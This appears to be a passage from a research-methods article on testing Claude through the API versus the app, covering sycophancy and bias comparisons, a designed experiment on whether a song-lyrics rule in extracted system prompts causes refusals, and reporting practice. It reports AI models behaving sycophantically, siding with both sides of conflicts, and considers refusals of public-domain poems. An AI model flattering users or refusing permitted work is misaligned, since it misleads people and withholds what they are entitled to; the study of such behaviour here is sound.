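| Common misconceptions | Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 86.5% | 90.6% |

Adding the published prompt to the API brought Opus closer to the app on social bias but further from it on sycophancy. Opus was most sycophantic in the app, and the prompt made it less sycophantic in the API. Someone who tested only the API, with and without the prompt, would conclude that Anthropic's instructions make Opus less sycophantic, and might then tell users that they have less to worry about than the bare API suggests.

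Adding the prompt did not close the gap with the app. Over all nine tests, the average distance from the app grew from 2.6 to 4.0 points for Opus and from 3.1 to 3.4 for Sonnet. Wang and colleagues report that the average distance for all five systems they tested with prompts fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the rows of their results table gives a rise from 3.8 to 4.2, so they may have calculated the figure differently.

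Answers were most consistent through the bare API, which gave the same result to a repeated question 97.2% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the API with a prompt and 94.8% for the app. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy, so they probably don't explain the gap in accuracy scores.

The failure is hard to interpret as evidence about Anthropic's published text, because Wang and colleagues don't specify where their Claude prompts came from. They describe the prompts as publicly circulated and possibly incomplete or out of date, and cite *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which used both official and community-sourced prompts. If they used the published core, it was a poor substitute even with all tools off. Longer extracted copies would have described tools that were switched off in the app's version of the test.

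Wang and colleagues calculate the factual scores only from questions that Claude attempted, so a prompt that encourages Claude to admit ignorance can raise its score without making it any better informed.

The difference between app and API results varies in size and direction, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to API results. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and generally found more sycophancy in the apps. But DeepSeek sided with both people in a conflict in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through its API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, it found more in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), models' answers to personality questionnaires came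 across as less hostile through the API.

Klem and Peters suspect that instructions to be warm and supportive make the apps more sycophantic. The Opus results don't fit this explanation well, because the circulated prompt made Opus less sycophantic, though it may have been the wrong prompt.

### A worked experiment on song lyrics

The lyrics ban is a good subject for a more careful experiment. Fable 5 is a suitable model because the ban is in its extracted search block but not in its published core. Fable 5.1 is less suitable because its prompt would contain a ban in every condition.

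The experiment has four conditions, with the search block absent or present and the search tool inert or working. The published core, the date and the tool's definition stay the same in all four. Keeping the definition constant matters because visible tools alone made open-weight models refuse less often. An inert tool accepts Claude's call but always returns no results. A working tool returns pages the researcher recorded in advance, so every run gets the same ones.

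The block should go in the system field, not the user's message, because models are supposed to give instructions in a system prompt priority over a user's, as Neumann and colleagues explain. The block also makes the prompt thousands of words longer, and the added length alone could affect Claude. The best control is probably the same block with only the copyright passages replaced by neutral text of equal length. This would test the copyright passages while keeping the search instructions in every condition.

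Each request asks for the first verse of a different song still under copyright. "Let It Go" has to be left out because the block contains a model answer for it. A program can compare each reply with the real lyrics, and a person who doesn't know which condition produced the reply can decide whether Claude declined. Replies such as "I couldn't find the lyrics" will be common with the inert tool and shouldn't count as refusals. Empty replies with a refusal code should be counted separately.

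The number of requests depends on the size of the effect. To compare two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about

n = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Suppose Claude refuses 20% of requests without the block and 35% with it. These rates are invented. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 requests per condition and 540 in all.

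The real rates could be much higher. If Claude refused 95% of requests without the block and 98% with it, each condition would need about 585 requests. A pilot with twenty or thirty songs would show whether the experiment is worth running.

The four conditions also show whether the block has a different effect when the tool works. The table continues the invented example.

| | Block absent | Block present | Effect of the block |
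|---|---|---|---|
| Inert tool | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Working tool | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(40 − 10) − (35 − 20) = 15 percentage points

Here, a working tool makes Claude refuse less often when the block is absent, perhaps because the lyrics are in the search results and easy to copy, and slightly more often when the block is present. A researcher who tested the block only with an inert tool would have measured half of its effect. If the interaction had been negative, the same test would have overstated the effect.

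Interactions are harder to measure because the errors of all four rates add up. With 135 requests per condition, the study would have a little over a 50% chance of detecting this interaction. For an 80% chance, it would need 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275 + 0.09 + 0.24) / 0.0225, or about 250 requests per condition. An interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many.

These formulas assume independent requests. Asking for the same verse 135 times would show how Claude treats one song, not lyrics in general. But using the same list of songs in all four conditions is fine, and normally makes the comparison more precise.

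Old poems would better test the effect of the prompt's wording. Claude has no copyright reason to withhold an ode by Keats, but the Fable 5 search block bans reciting poems and makes no exception for old works. If Claude recited the ode without the block and refused with it, training would be an unlikely explanation for the refusal.

Even a clear result would show only that the text can cause refusals in Fable 5 through the API. To check whether this also happens in the app, the researcher could send the same 135 requests to Claude.ai, once with search on and once with search off. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace the 270 requests would take two three-hour periods. They warn that a platform's terms of service may restrict automated use, so the researcher may have to type the requests by hand. Typing would also avoid a problem with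 one of the apps they tested, which turned longer pasted questions into file attachments.

### Official text or extracted text

Researchers can use the published prompt, which is incomplete, or an extracted one, which is unverified. Anthropic vouches for the published prompt's wording and date, and anyone can repeat an experiment with exactly the same text. But researchers who use it can't measure the effects of rules it leaves out. For example, if Claude readily supplies lyrics with the published Fable 5 core prompt, that result doesn't show how it would respond with the search instructions included.

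An extracted prompt can produce a false effect as well as hide a real one. If the copy contains a rule that Anthropic never wrote, Claude may follow it, and researchers will then measure a large, repeatable effect that does not occur in the app.

Researchers should choose which prompt text to use based on the claim they are testing. The published core is safer for a study of swearing or bullet points in chat, because adding thousands of unverified words would increase the risk of error more than it would improve realism. A study of lyrics, quotations, files or memory needs extracted text, since the published core contains few or no instructions about them.

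Researchers usually don't need to paste in a whole extracted prompt. A researcher studying lyrics can compare the relevant block in two extracted copies from different accounts, add the matching passages to the published prompt, and test the others separately. Most of the prompt is then official, and the uncertain part is small enough to check.

The two texts don't fit together perfectly, because the published core is written for chats with search off. A realistic version would replace the core's passages on products and recent events with those from a copy extracted with search on. Someone who only wants to measure the effect of the lyrics rule can leave the mismatch in place, since it is the same in every condition.

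A researcher with time for only one extra test should repeat the main comparison with a second extracted copy. A result that holds with both copies is less likely to depend on one collector's mistake. If the result appears with only one, the differences between the copies provide a short list of possible causes.

### What to report

Readers can't judge any of this from a sentence such as "we tested Claude with its system prompt". *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting the type of access, the exact API name and version, and whether the model saw one continuing conversation or separate requests. The researchers name the service they used to reach the models, give their software version, and state that each request contained one system message and one user message. A study that rebuilds Claude.ai also has to report which prompt text and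 tools it used.

| Item | Example for the lyrics experiment |
|---|---|
| Date | The dates of all runs, and the fixed date inserted in the prompt |
| Model | claude-fable-5 through the API, with the reasoning setting |
| Enabled features | Web search only; no files, memory, saved preferences or style |
| Source of each block | Core from Anthropic's page, entry of 9 June 2026; search block from a named extracted copy, with its date and any edits |
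| Tool status | Definition visible in every condition; results empty or recorded in advance |
| Outcomes | Separate counts of lyrics supplied, refusals in words, empty blocked replies and failed searches |

For tests in the app, the entry on features should also record the subscription plan and whether the account was new. The researcher should save the complete prompt for each condition with the results, because Anthropic may revise its page and collectors may replace their files. If copyright or privacy prevents the researcher from publishing the full text, others can at least ask for the saved copy and run the same comparison.
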